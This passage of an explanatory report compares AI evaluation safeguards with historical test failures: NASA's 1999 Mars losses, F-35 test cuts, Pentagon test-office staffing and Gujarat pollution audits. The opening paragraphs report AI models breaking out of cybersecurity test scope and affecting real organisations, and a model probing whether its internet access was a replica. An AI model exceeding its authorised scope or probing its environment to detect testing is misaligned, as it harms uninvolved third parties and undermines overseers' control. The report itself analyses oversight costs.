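A rule like this requires someone on duty all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least four full-time staff, or about five with holidays and illness. At $150,000 each, five would cost $750,000 a year. OpenAI can spread that over thousands of tests, but it would take up 7.5% of CAISSI's budget and is almost 19 times what the Princeton team spent on computing for HAL. Small testers could share a monitoring service or use software that stops a run automatically. If they can do neither, stricter rules may mean that fewer outsiders can test the most dangerous abilities. The extra checks also take time, which is already scarce when a developer gives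 testers only a few days before release.

Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and rent servers, so a model may appear less dangerous in a sealed test than it would be in a criminal's hands. AISI used to allow internet access in its cybersecurity tests by default. In 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default. Anthropic's rules still allow it for some tests, provided the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far.

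A tester can recover some of the realism by building copies of websites, email services and software libraries inside a sealed environment. If an engineer earning $150,000 a year needed three weeks for each copy, 20 copies would cost about $173,000, and somebody would have to update them as the originals changed. A sealed environment without the copies would be much cheaper, but it might make some tasks impossible, and impossible tasks were part of the problem at OpenAI.

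As test environments become more convincing, a model can more easily mistake a real company for part of the test. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Anthropic therefore now advises testers to instruct a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access.

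## NASA's two Mars losses of 1999

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough about its budgets and schedules to show whether money or time pressure contributed to the 2026 break-outs. NASA was more open after it lost two Mars missions about ten weeks apart in 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, flew too low into the planet's atmosphere in September. Mars Polar Lander vanished during its landing in December, along with two small probes it was carrying, called Deep Space 2. Investigators who questioned the engineers and read the test records found that a mix-up of units had caused the loss of the orbiter and a software flaw had probably destroyed the lander, both errors that ordinary tests could have caught.

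### Faster, better, cheaper

In May 1992 Daniel Goldin, NASA's new head, asked staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the agency's Californian centre for deep-space missions, how they could do everything "better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety". Under the policy that followed, NASA flew many small spacecraft instead of a few large ones. JPL had usually run one to four flight projects at a time, but within three years it was running 10 to 15.

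NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) explains that its reviewers, led by Thomas Young, found no established definition of the agency's "faster, better, cheaper" policy and had to write one. Their definition allowed engineers to save time by cutting redundant work and to take risks with new technology, but required them to keep proven practices such as independent reviews and realistic tests. Before then, each project manager had decided which practices to keep.

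Mars missions are hard to make cheaper because so much is fixed in advance. The launch window lasts about a month, and the next one comes some 26 months later. NASA had also fixed the rocket, the instruments and the price. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) argued that with these four things fixed, only the risk and the margins (reserves of time, money and weight) could change. The orbiter and the lander, which JPL managed as a single project called Mars '98, had too little margin of all three kinds. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the lander had a weight margin of 15% at an early design review, when at least 25% would have been prudent. Removing weight then took up time that engineers could have spent reducing other risks.

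Deep Space 1, a test of new technology, also had thin margins, but it did not have to launch in a particular month. JPL launched it several months late with reduced goals, and it succeeded.

### Two spacecraft for the price of one

Mars Pathfinder, which landed a small rover in July 1997, was the model for a cheap Mars mission. The table compares its development costs with those of Mars '98, in millions of 1999 dollars, excluding launch and operations.

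| | Pathfinder | Mars '98 (orbiter and lander) |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparation for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Scientific instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | none |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | **196** | **188** |

JPL and its contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, had to build two spacecraft, with about three times as much science as Pathfinder, for slightly less than Pathfinder had cost. On management and mission engineering, the work that helps the products of separate teams fit together, they spent about half what was spent on Pathfinder.

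Young's team concluded that the two Mars '98 spacecraft were together underfunded by at least 30%, even allowing for the savings from developing them jointly. The shortfall was about $56 million if the 30% is a share of what the project received, or about $81 million if it is a share of what the project needed. The estimate is rough because it rests mainly on the comparison with other missions.

The cost of each spacecraft is less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* gives $125 million for the orbiter. JPL's review board wrote that the project had to deliver the lander for about half the cost of Pathfinder, and half would be $98 million. These figures add up to more than $188 million, so they probably don't count the same things.

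### Mars Climate Orbiter: pounds and newtons

Spinning wheels kept the orbiter steady. Its only solar panel stuck out on one side, so sunlight pushed on it unevenly and the wheels had to spin faster and faster to compensate. Small thrusters fired periodically to let the wheels slow down, and each firing also nudged the orbiter slightly off course. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter over every day to cancel the effect of the sunlight, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected.

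After each firing, a Lockheed Martin program on the ground calculated the thrusters' impulse, which is force multiplied by time, and put the result in a file for JPL's navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-force seconds.

**1 pound-force second = 4.45 newton-seconds**

The file therefore listed an impulse of 445 newton-seconds as 100, which the navigators' software treated as 100 newton-seconds. Every correction for a thruster firing was too small by a factor of 4.45.

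NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains why nobody found the error during a flight of more than nine months. For the first four months the files had formatting faults, and the navigators worked from emails about when the thrusters had fired. They began using the files in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the numbers understated the effect of the firings. But they tracked the orbiter by its radio signal, which reveals motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was sideways. The orbiter also calculated the effect of each firing in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch.

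As the orbiter approached Mars, the estimates of how close it would pass kept falling. It could survive down to about 80 kilometres.

| Time | Lowest altitude |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, September 15 | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss | 57 km |

The flight plan allowed for a fifth course correction in an emergency, and the team discussed it shortly before arrival. But they had not finished the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and they let the orbiter continue. It disappeared on September 23. The navigators consulted the spacecraft's engineers four days later, and the error was found two days after that.

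Several earlier checks could have saved the mission. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had tested the ground software end to end, from thruster data to predicted course. The programmers and testers had the specification but did not use it properly. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), a safety lesson for staff, attributes the loss to verification and validation that did not confirm that the software met its requirements. The failure was specifically one of verification, because the requirement was correct and the software did not meet it.

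Checking the file against a hand calculation would have cost very little. A full test of the program, if it had taken an engineer earning $150,000 a year two months, would have cost $25,000, or one five-thousandth of the cost of the $125 million orbiter. Understaffing better explains why the navigators did not resolve the discrepancies they saw. The orbiter had one navigator and a team leader, in a group running three Mars missions at once.

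### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown in mid-air

The lander was designed to descend by parachute, then on rocket engines, and to shut the engines off as soon as a leg touched the ground. If the engines ran on for more than about a twentieth of a second, they could tip it over. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the review board's detailed technical findings, sets out what probably happened:

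1. About 1,500 metres above the ground, the legs unfolded. The jolt made a magnetic sensor in at least one leg signal contact for a few hundredths of a second.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it recorded a touchdown.
3. The false signal ended, but the software did not erase the record.
4. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. It found none, began to act on the stored record, and shut off the engines.
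5. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour), instead of the planned 2.5.

One extra line of code to reset the record at each reading would have prevented this. Engineers added that line to the software for the next lander.

The outcome depended on how long the false signal lasted. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not produce two positive readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For lengths in between, the chance of two positive readings was (t − 10)/10, where t is the length in milliseconds, assuming the readings fell at random moments. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of the next lander in a chamber that imitated Martian conditions. The signals from the three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds the first time and 16, 12 and 25 the second. The engines would have stopped early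 both times, because one leg was enough and each test produced a signal longer than 20 milliseconds.

Some engineers already knew about the false signals. To deal with them, the requirements for the whole lander included a rule against using the sensors until it was close to the ground. But nobody copied that rule into the software requirements, so the programmers did not build in the protection and the testers did not look for it. A test of the legs in June 1997 showed the signal. Two weeks later a group reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there. This was closer to a failure of validation than the orbiter's units error was, because the software requirements were incomplete.

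On June 4, 1998, engineers unfolded the legs of the actual lander with the touchdown software running and saw no false touchdown signal. When technicians pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing, the software did not detect it, because the sensors were wired incorrectly as a result of an error in a drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the feet again, and the software detected a touchdown, but they did not repeat the leg-unfolding test.

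JPL's board wrote only that repeating the test "might have detected" the flaw. The chances were probably good, because most of the leg tests produced signals long enough to trigger it. But someone would also have had to keep the software running until it shut off the engines, or inspect its stored record.

After the orbiter was lost, JPL had another chance to find the lander's flaw. It assembled more than 50 senior experts, who reviewed documents and listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the lander could fail. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. The flaw emerged only later, when an engineer testing the next lander accidentally pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines cut out.

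The cause is only probable, because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL's board considered 33 possible failures and could rule out only two. It rated seven as plausible, though it had little doubt that the engines had shut down too early.

### Dropped checks and the reasons for them

| Check | What happened | Reason in the official reports |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test of the orbiter's ground software | Apparently not done | Poor training and weak process |
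| Formal report of the navigation discrepancies | Staff used email and informal discussion | Lack of discipline in reporting problems |
| Orbiter's fifth course correction | Discussed but not prepared | Poor planning and conflicts with the arrival schedule |
| Leg test after the lander's rewiring | Not repeated | No specific reason |
| Data from the lander's descent | Left out of the design | Cost, since it would not help the lander land |
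| Crash test of a complete, powered Deep Space 2 probe | Deleted midway through the project | Schedule, and a better use for the test probe |

Only the last two were open decisions to save time or money, and senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters approved both. The others happened without anyone deciding to accept the risk. Brooks similarly warned that an overloaded project gets smaller without anyone announcing it.

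The lander project also had a policy of replacing tests with analysis and computer models where possible. JPL's board later rated the checks on 44 of the lander's functions and judged them inadequate for 8 of the 13 functions that engineers had checked by analysis, but for only 5 of the 27 they had tested. Engineers tend to use analysis where a test is difficult, so the substitution may not explain the whole difference. Still, some of the models had not been properly compared with real tests, so nobody had measured the risk that came with the savings.

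The investigators disagreed about how far to blame the budget. Young's team called inadequate funding the dominant problem of Mars '98. JPL's board described a project under severe financial pressure from the beginning. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and some worked 80. Many important areas each depended on one person, with no colleague to notice a mistake. In its second report (NASA, March 2000), the orbiter's investigation board acknowledged the cuts but wrote that "more importantly" the project had lacked discipline in developing, checking and operating the spacecraft.

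Eight of the 15 members of JPL's board worked at the laboratory or had retired from it, so an explanation based on money was convenient for them. The orbiter's board, led by the director of another NASA centre, had less reason to spare JPL. But Young's team, drawn from government, industry and universities, also put funding first.

The evidence supports both explanations. A shortage of money explains the exhausted staff and the missing navigators, but the units check and the repeated leg test would have cost almost nothing by comparison. Poor communication made the shortage worse. JPL's managers believed that NASA headquarters would not allow any cost increase, and they presented a positive picture instead of describing the risks frankly. Headquarters took this as agreement that the budget was sufficient. Lockheed Martin had also bid aggressively for the work, and its senior managers did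 not formally warn JPL about the risks.

### When cheap failures are worth accepting

Young's team reviewed six of JPL's missions under the policy. Pathfinder, Deep Space 1 and Mars Global Surveyor succeeded, while the two Mars '98 spacecraft and Deep Space 2 failed. The team called this failure rate unacceptable but recommended keeping the policy because NASA could not afford its plans any other way. Flying many small missions also spreads the risk and lets engineers use what they learn from one mission in the next.

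A simple calculation supports this position. If a probe costs c and has a chance p of success, then on average:

**cost per success = c ÷ p**

Mars '98 cost $94 million per spacecraft. At a 50% success rate, each success would cost $188 million. A hypothetical large probe that costs $800 million and succeeds 95% of the time would cost $842 million per success. The cheap probes are better value unless each success of the large one returns more than about 4.5 times as much science.

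By the same formula, the final round of savings looks like poor value. If proper staffing and testing had required 30% more money, or $122 million per spacecraft, the extra spending would have been worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of success from 50% to above 65%. At 90%, each success would have cost $136 million. Including the price of the rockets would strengthen the case for testing, since a failed spacecraft wastes its launch too. However, the 50% figure is uncertain because it comes from just six missions and has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

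The argument also assumes that failures are independent. If four probes each have a 50% chance of success and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all four is about 6%. If one shared flaw determines whether they all succeed or all fail, the chance is 50%. The two Mars '98 spacecraft shared a contractor, a budget and an overstretched operations team. The next lander had the same touchdown flaw until the engineer's slip exposed it, so NASA could have lost two landers in the same way.

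The programme must also be able to afford the losses and learn from them, because a cheap mission that fails is worth much less if nobody can find out what went wrong. Engineers used the orbiter's data to identify the units error within six days. The lander sent no data during its descent, so they learned much less from its loss and needed months of analysis and tests to reach a probable cause. JPL's board considered the decision to omit descent data defensible for the lander project alone, but indefensible for a programme that meant to keep landing on Mars.

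Finally, the people who accept the risk should be the ones who bear it. A robot that crashes on Mars wastes taxpayers' money and years of scientists' work, but it injures nobody. A fighter aircraft that crashes can kill its pilot, and an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers can harm people who never accepted the risk. AI failures are also less likely to be independent, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

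### What NASA changed

Young's team recommended that JPL set up a Mars office reporting directly to the laboratory's director, and that one person at NASA headquarters manage all the programme's requirements and money. It wanted contractors to formally report risks and departures from accepted practice. It also told managers not to launch a spacecraft that wasn't ready, even if that meant waiting 26 months. The orbiter's board advised NASA to hold money in reserve, and to find more funds for an underfunded project or consider cancelling it.

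NASA also turned the two failures into guidance for later projects. *Deficiencies in Mission Critical Software Development for Mars Climate Orbiter (1999)* (2000) advises teams to identify the software a mission depends on and review it properly. *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) tells engineers to repeat a test after correcting a fault in it or changing the hardware or software, unless they have a clear reason not to.

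The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* reported that engineers had corrected the touchdown flaw in the next lander, but that it might not fly until 2003 or later. NASA used that lander for the Phoenix mission, which sent data during its descent and landed safely in 2008.

NASA also has a specialist centre, the Independent Verification and Validation Facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, whose engineers check the software of selected missions separately from the teams that write it. NASA has paid for much of this work centrally, which gives a project manager less reason to drop it when money is short. The facility had existed for several years when the orbiter was launched, but the investigators could not establish that anyone had independently checked the program that used the wrong units. An independent check could have helped only if somebody had recognised that the program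 was critical and sent it for checking.

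## The F-35 fighter and the Pentagon's test office

In 2007 the F-35 fighter programme deliberately cut its testing, under a written plan that the Pentagon's independent tester opposed. By contrast, most of the checks that could have prevented the loss of NASA's Mars spacecraft lapsed without anyone openly deciding to accept the risk. Congress's auditors reviewed the F-35 programme every year, so there is a good record of what the cut saved and what followed.

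### Test flights traded for a cash reserve

The F-35, or Joint Strike Fighter, is a stealth aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions: one for ordinary runways, one that can land vertically and one for aircraft carriers. Development began in October 2001. The programme started with 10% of the contract's value in a management reserve for unforeseen problems. Managers expected to spend the reserve at about the same pace as the rest of the contract.

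The F-35 programme spent its reserve quickly, according to *Joint Strike Fighter* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The programme had spent about $1.4 billion of the reserve since 2004, mostly on problems with engineering drawings, suppliers and production. By mid-2007 it had used two thirds of its development budget to do half the work. It had $400 million left in reserve, with six years of development to go and $950 million in known cost risks.

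In September 2007, the Office of the Secretary of Defense approved a plan to remove two of the 15 test aircraft and about 850 test flights, and to cut the contractor's staff sooner. Officials had also considered doing nothing, or taking money from the budget for buying aircraft. The plan would return between $470 million and $650 million to the reserve, bringing it to about $1 billion. The savings were at most 1.5% of the estimated $44.2 billion development cost. Managers had already cut the flight programme twice, and the three cuts together reduced the number of planned flights from 6,979 to 5,147 in about two years.

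The programme planned to make up for the lost flights with computer models, ground laboratories and an airliner carrying the F-35's electronics. Pilots would also collect more data on each flight and skip some of the steps they normally take in working up to an aircraft's limits.

Supporters of the plan argued that without it the contract would probably run over budget in 2008. They saw it as a stopgap that would postpone a larger reorganisation until managers knew more about the aircraft and its future costs. Their concern about an overrun was reasonable, because a project with no reserve has to stop or ask for money whenever something goes wrong.

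The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, recommended keeping the aircraft because the remaining ones could not keep up with the planned combat tests, or with tests of how the F-35 worked on ships and how visible it was to radar. Other defence offices objected that the plan did nothing about the late drawings and missing parts that had emptied the reserve. GAO agreed with the critics and concluded that the plan exchanged "known cost risk today for unknown cost and schedule risk in the future".

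The test office's objection did not stop the plan. The same development budget paid for test flights and everything else, so managers who ran short could take money from testing.

### Buying aircraft before the tests end

The cut was riskier because the Pentagon was already buying F-35s. Concurrency means producing a system while its developers are still testing it. It can deliver weapons years earlier, and it keeps a factory and its workforce busy. But if a test then reveals a fault, engineers have to correct the finished aircraft as well as the design:

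**cost of a fault = redesign + (aircraft already built × cost of changing each one)**

If a repair costs $2 million per aircraft, fixing a fault found when 30 aircraft exist costs $60 million. Fixing the same fault when 360 exist costs $720 million, more than the 2007 plan would have returned to the reserve. The aircraft are also out of service during the repairs, and mechanics have to maintain several versions until the work is finished.

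GAO figures published in March 2007 show that the Pentagon had planned a large overlap before it cut the tests. Two years later, GAO found a much larger overlap.

| Year | 2007 plan: flight tests completed | 2007 plan: aircraft bought | 2009 plan: flight tests completed | 2009 plan: aircraft bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 30 | 2% | 30 |
| 2010 | 35% | 60 | 9% | 62 |
| 2011 | 56% | 103 | 34% | 132 |

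Under the first plan, the Pentagon would have bought 60 aircraft by the time it had completed about a third of the flight tests. Under the second it would have bought 132. By the end of flight testing it might have bought 360, for $57 billion.

The percentages fell because the test aircraft were late. The contractor was making about three months' progress for every four months of effort, and by January 2008 pilots had made only about 25 test flights. Meanwhile the Pentagon had decided to buy production aircraft faster. The 2007 cut in test flights should have raised the percentages, because it made each remaining flight a larger share of the total.

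### Restored tests, retrofits and a ten-year delay

In February 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates reorganised the programme. He added about $2.8 billion and 13 months to development, and cut planned purchases over the next five years by 122 aircraft. The testers got another carrier-version aircraft, the same type as one of the two removed in 2007, and the use of up to three production aircraft. A second reorganisation in 2011 added about $4.6 billion. GAO now lists its recommendation to revisit the 2007 plan (GAO 2008) as implemented. Development flying ended in April 2018 after more than 9,200 flights, nearly 80% more than the November 2007 plan allowed.

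Concurrency also proved expensive. By 2013 the Pentagon expected to spend about $1.7 billion retrofitting early aircraft to correct faults found in testing. That is around three times what the 2007 plan returned to the reserve, but less than 1% of the cost of acquiring the whole fleet. A defender of concurrency could call it an acceptable price for getting aircraft sooner, although the figure doesn't account for the time those aircraft spent out of use.

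The missing flights do not account for all these costs. When Gates restored the tests, pilots had completed only a few per cent of the programme, so most of the flights that the 2007 plan cut would not have happened yet even under the original plan. The table gives a rough breakdown of the causes.

| Problem | Main causes | Likely effect of the 2007 cut |
|---|---|---|
| $7.5 billion and 18 months added in 2004 | Excess weight | None, because it came earlier |
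| Late test aircraft | Late drawings, design changes and missing parts | Little, though the plan left these causes in place |
| Retrofits to early aircraft | Buying before testing had finished | Probably small |
| Shortage of test aircraft | Late production and the removal of two aircraft | Direct, until the Pentagon replaced them |
| Late approval of full-rate production | Slow development, software and a late simulator | Probably small |

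The last and longest delay was to the decision on full-rate production, the final approval for mass manufacture. In 2008 the Pentagon expected to make that decision in October 2013. It gave the approval in March 2024, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter in the latest annual report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 aircraft to the United States and its allies, so the decision came too late to keep them from buying a large fleet of unproven aircraft.

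The armed forces have since repeated the mistake with an upgrade called TR-3, which gives the F-35 new computers and cockpit displays. Lockheed Martin built aircraft with the new equipment before the software worked properly, and some went into storage. The armed forces then accepted the aircraft with software that lacked some combat functions. They had 158 of them by the end of September 2025, and DOT&E reported in March 2026 that none of those delivered so far was ready for combat.

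### What simulation can replace

The F-35 programme turned to simulation for two reasons. In 2007 managers wanted it to replace flights they could have made but did not want to pay for. GAO warned in 2009 that nobody had yet shown that simulation could replace so much flying. The final trials also required simulation to test the aircraft against large numbers of modern air defences and enemy fighters. American test ranges do not have enough realistic copies of these threats, and flying some tactics in the open could reveal secrets.

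Lockheed Martin worked on a simulator for these trials until 2015, when the Pentagon gave the job to a Navy-led project, the Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland. The formal trials began in December 2018, and the Pentagon hoped to approve full-rate production about a year later. But the simulator was not ready, and crews did not finish the simulated missions until September 2023.

A simulator takes so long to build partly because engineers must check it against reality. Once it works, each extra run is cheap, and averaging many runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct errors in the model. If a simulator overstates a pilot's chance of surviving a mission by ten percentage points, the average will still be ten points too high after a million runs. Engineers can find such an error only by comparing the simulator's predictions with real flights, so a programme that cuts its flights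 also loses the data it needs to trust the simulation.

The work also has to be repeated as the aircraft changes. The programme had planned to release one recent version of the F-35's software to pilots in March 2023. Engineers began installing a model of that version in August 2024, and the test office did not expect them to finish checking the model for use in trials until early fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

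DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) strongly supports using simulation to supplement live tests, provided that someone pays to validate the simulations. During the year, the office rejected only one test plan and one broader test strategy, both because they lacked resources for that validation.

### A tester that does not buy the weapons

Congress created the test office in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) links the vote to two scandals, M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire tests, which show how well a weapon and its crew withstand real munitions. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing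 reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The armed forces buy the weapons and usually test them with their own units. DOT&E approves the test plans, observes important tests and judges whether the testing was good enough and whether the weapon works. It reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so a service that wants a weapon cannot keep an unfavourable verdict from lawmakers. But the office is part of the Pentagon, and the secretary has great influence over its staff and budget.

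On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff before the order, so the cut was about half. Critics often put it near three quarters because they count only civilian posts, including vacant ones. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Its budget fell by nearly 80%.

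Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), justified the cut by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the order did not explain who had done the review behind it, how they had calculated the savings or why they had settled on 30 people.

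Salaries can account for only a small part of the savings. If each of the 96 civilian posts cost $250,000 a year with benefits, removing them would save $24 million. Most of the rest would have to come from contractors and other spending. The order ended the office's support from staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that also managed the office's test data.

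The Pentagon has a point about duplication, since the armed forces already have their own testers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also acknowledges that the changes streamlined some of the office's processes. But a second opinion is useful because it comes from someone who did not choose the weapon. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cut might speed up weapons delivery, but feared losing independent oversight.

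The savings are 30 times the yearly budget of the American government's AI testing institute, but only 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon proposed to spend in 2027. The lost work would have paid for itself if it had kept that small a share of the money from going to weapons that do not work. Nobody has published a full comparison, which would also have to include the cost of the tests and delays that the office imposes on weapons programmes.

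### Fewer people and a shorter list

The office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of those removed had merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose from about two to nearly six. By January 2026, according to GAO, staffing had partly recovered to 45 civilian posts, or one for roughly every four programmes. Air warfare had 14 posts before the order, four just after it and six in January.

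Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, including some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work under the institute's contract stopped, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work.

The Pentagon's "middle tier" is a faster procurement route that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that Congress gave the test office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to examine more of these programmes, but that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 in February 2026. Staff worried that the armed forces could use this route to avoid some tests.

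These findings show a greater risk that faults will be missed. GAO did not identify any defective weapon that reached troops because of the cut, though one may take years to come to light. Congress's defence law for fiscal year 2026 already requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In August 2026 Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement, and asked for the analysis behind the $300 million.

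### The office's work in 2026, including military AI

DOT&E's latest annual report, published in March 2026, covers the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025. That year the office approved 87 test plans and published 43 reports. It judged 16 of 26 sets of tests adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, much as in earlier years, though its verdicts on the weapons were more varied.

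| Verdict | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable, meaning reliable and usable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Able to survive attack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These numbers are too small to show a trend, since each of the 2025 percentages has a standard error of 12 to 14 points. They are also weak evidence of the staff cut's effect, because Hegseth signed the order two thirds of the way through the year. In ten of its 28 weapons evaluations, the office lacked the data to reach a full verdict, in part because the armed forces had started using the weapons early.

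The F-35 programme was also short of money and people. Testers ran only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests, mainly because many specialists had left the test team. They also filed 17 fault reports on one version of the aircraft's software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

The office completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee about testing whether military AI systems can survive attack. Much of its advice in the annual report concerns what testers still need, including experts in software and data analysis to measure how well AI systems perform and what risks they carry. The office also wants simulated ranges that can run an autonomous weapon's real software and hardware under realistic conditions. It plans to study which skills the Pentagon's test workforce lacks after the recent cuts. An office with 45 civilian posts will have trouble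 hiring software and data experts when METR, AISI and the AI companies want them too.

The public may learn less about this work in future. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to its annual reports from its website, including reports 25 years old. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That is plausible, since an AI model could read the whole series in minutes, but removing the links probably hindered ordinary readers more than foreign intelligence services, because the reports were never classified and adversaries have had years to copy them. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the law requires an unclassified version for Congress and requires the Pentagon to publish such reports online. POGO found that many of the files were still open in mid-August to anyone who knew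 their addresses, and published links to them.

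## Who pays the examiner in pollution audits, drug approval and AI audits

The Pentagon's test office can report unwelcome findings partly because it does not buy the weapons it tests. Most private auditors are in a weaker position because the companies they examine choose and pay them. Economists tested an alternative in an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. In American drug approval, companies pay a public examiner they cannot choose. Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028, with the developers choosing and paying their auditors.

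### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, usually by a private firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

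Each plant hired its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the measurements for a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). From this gap, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

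Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
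4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

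| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of reported over true compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported almost 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found that fewer than 56% were. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the figures for airborne particles show. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

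Pollution was also lower at the plants in the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or about twice the legal limit of 30.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

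The result for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few plants under the ordinary audit system that had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but the cost estimate excludes some of what plants spent to reduce pollution.

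### When honesty pays

A simple inequality explains why the ordinary system failed. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly if

**q × F > V**

where q is the chance that someone catches a false report, F is the penalty if that happens, and V is the value of keeping the client happy, including future fees and any bribe. Each part of the reform changed at least one of these terms.

| Reform | Effect |
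|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lowers V, because the plant can't dismiss a strict auditor or hire a lenient one |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Lowers V, because the report doesn't affect the fee, and may raise F, because a well-paid auditor has more to lose |
| Re-checks | Raise q |
| Pay for accuracy | Raises F, by up to 17,500 rupees ($350) per audit |

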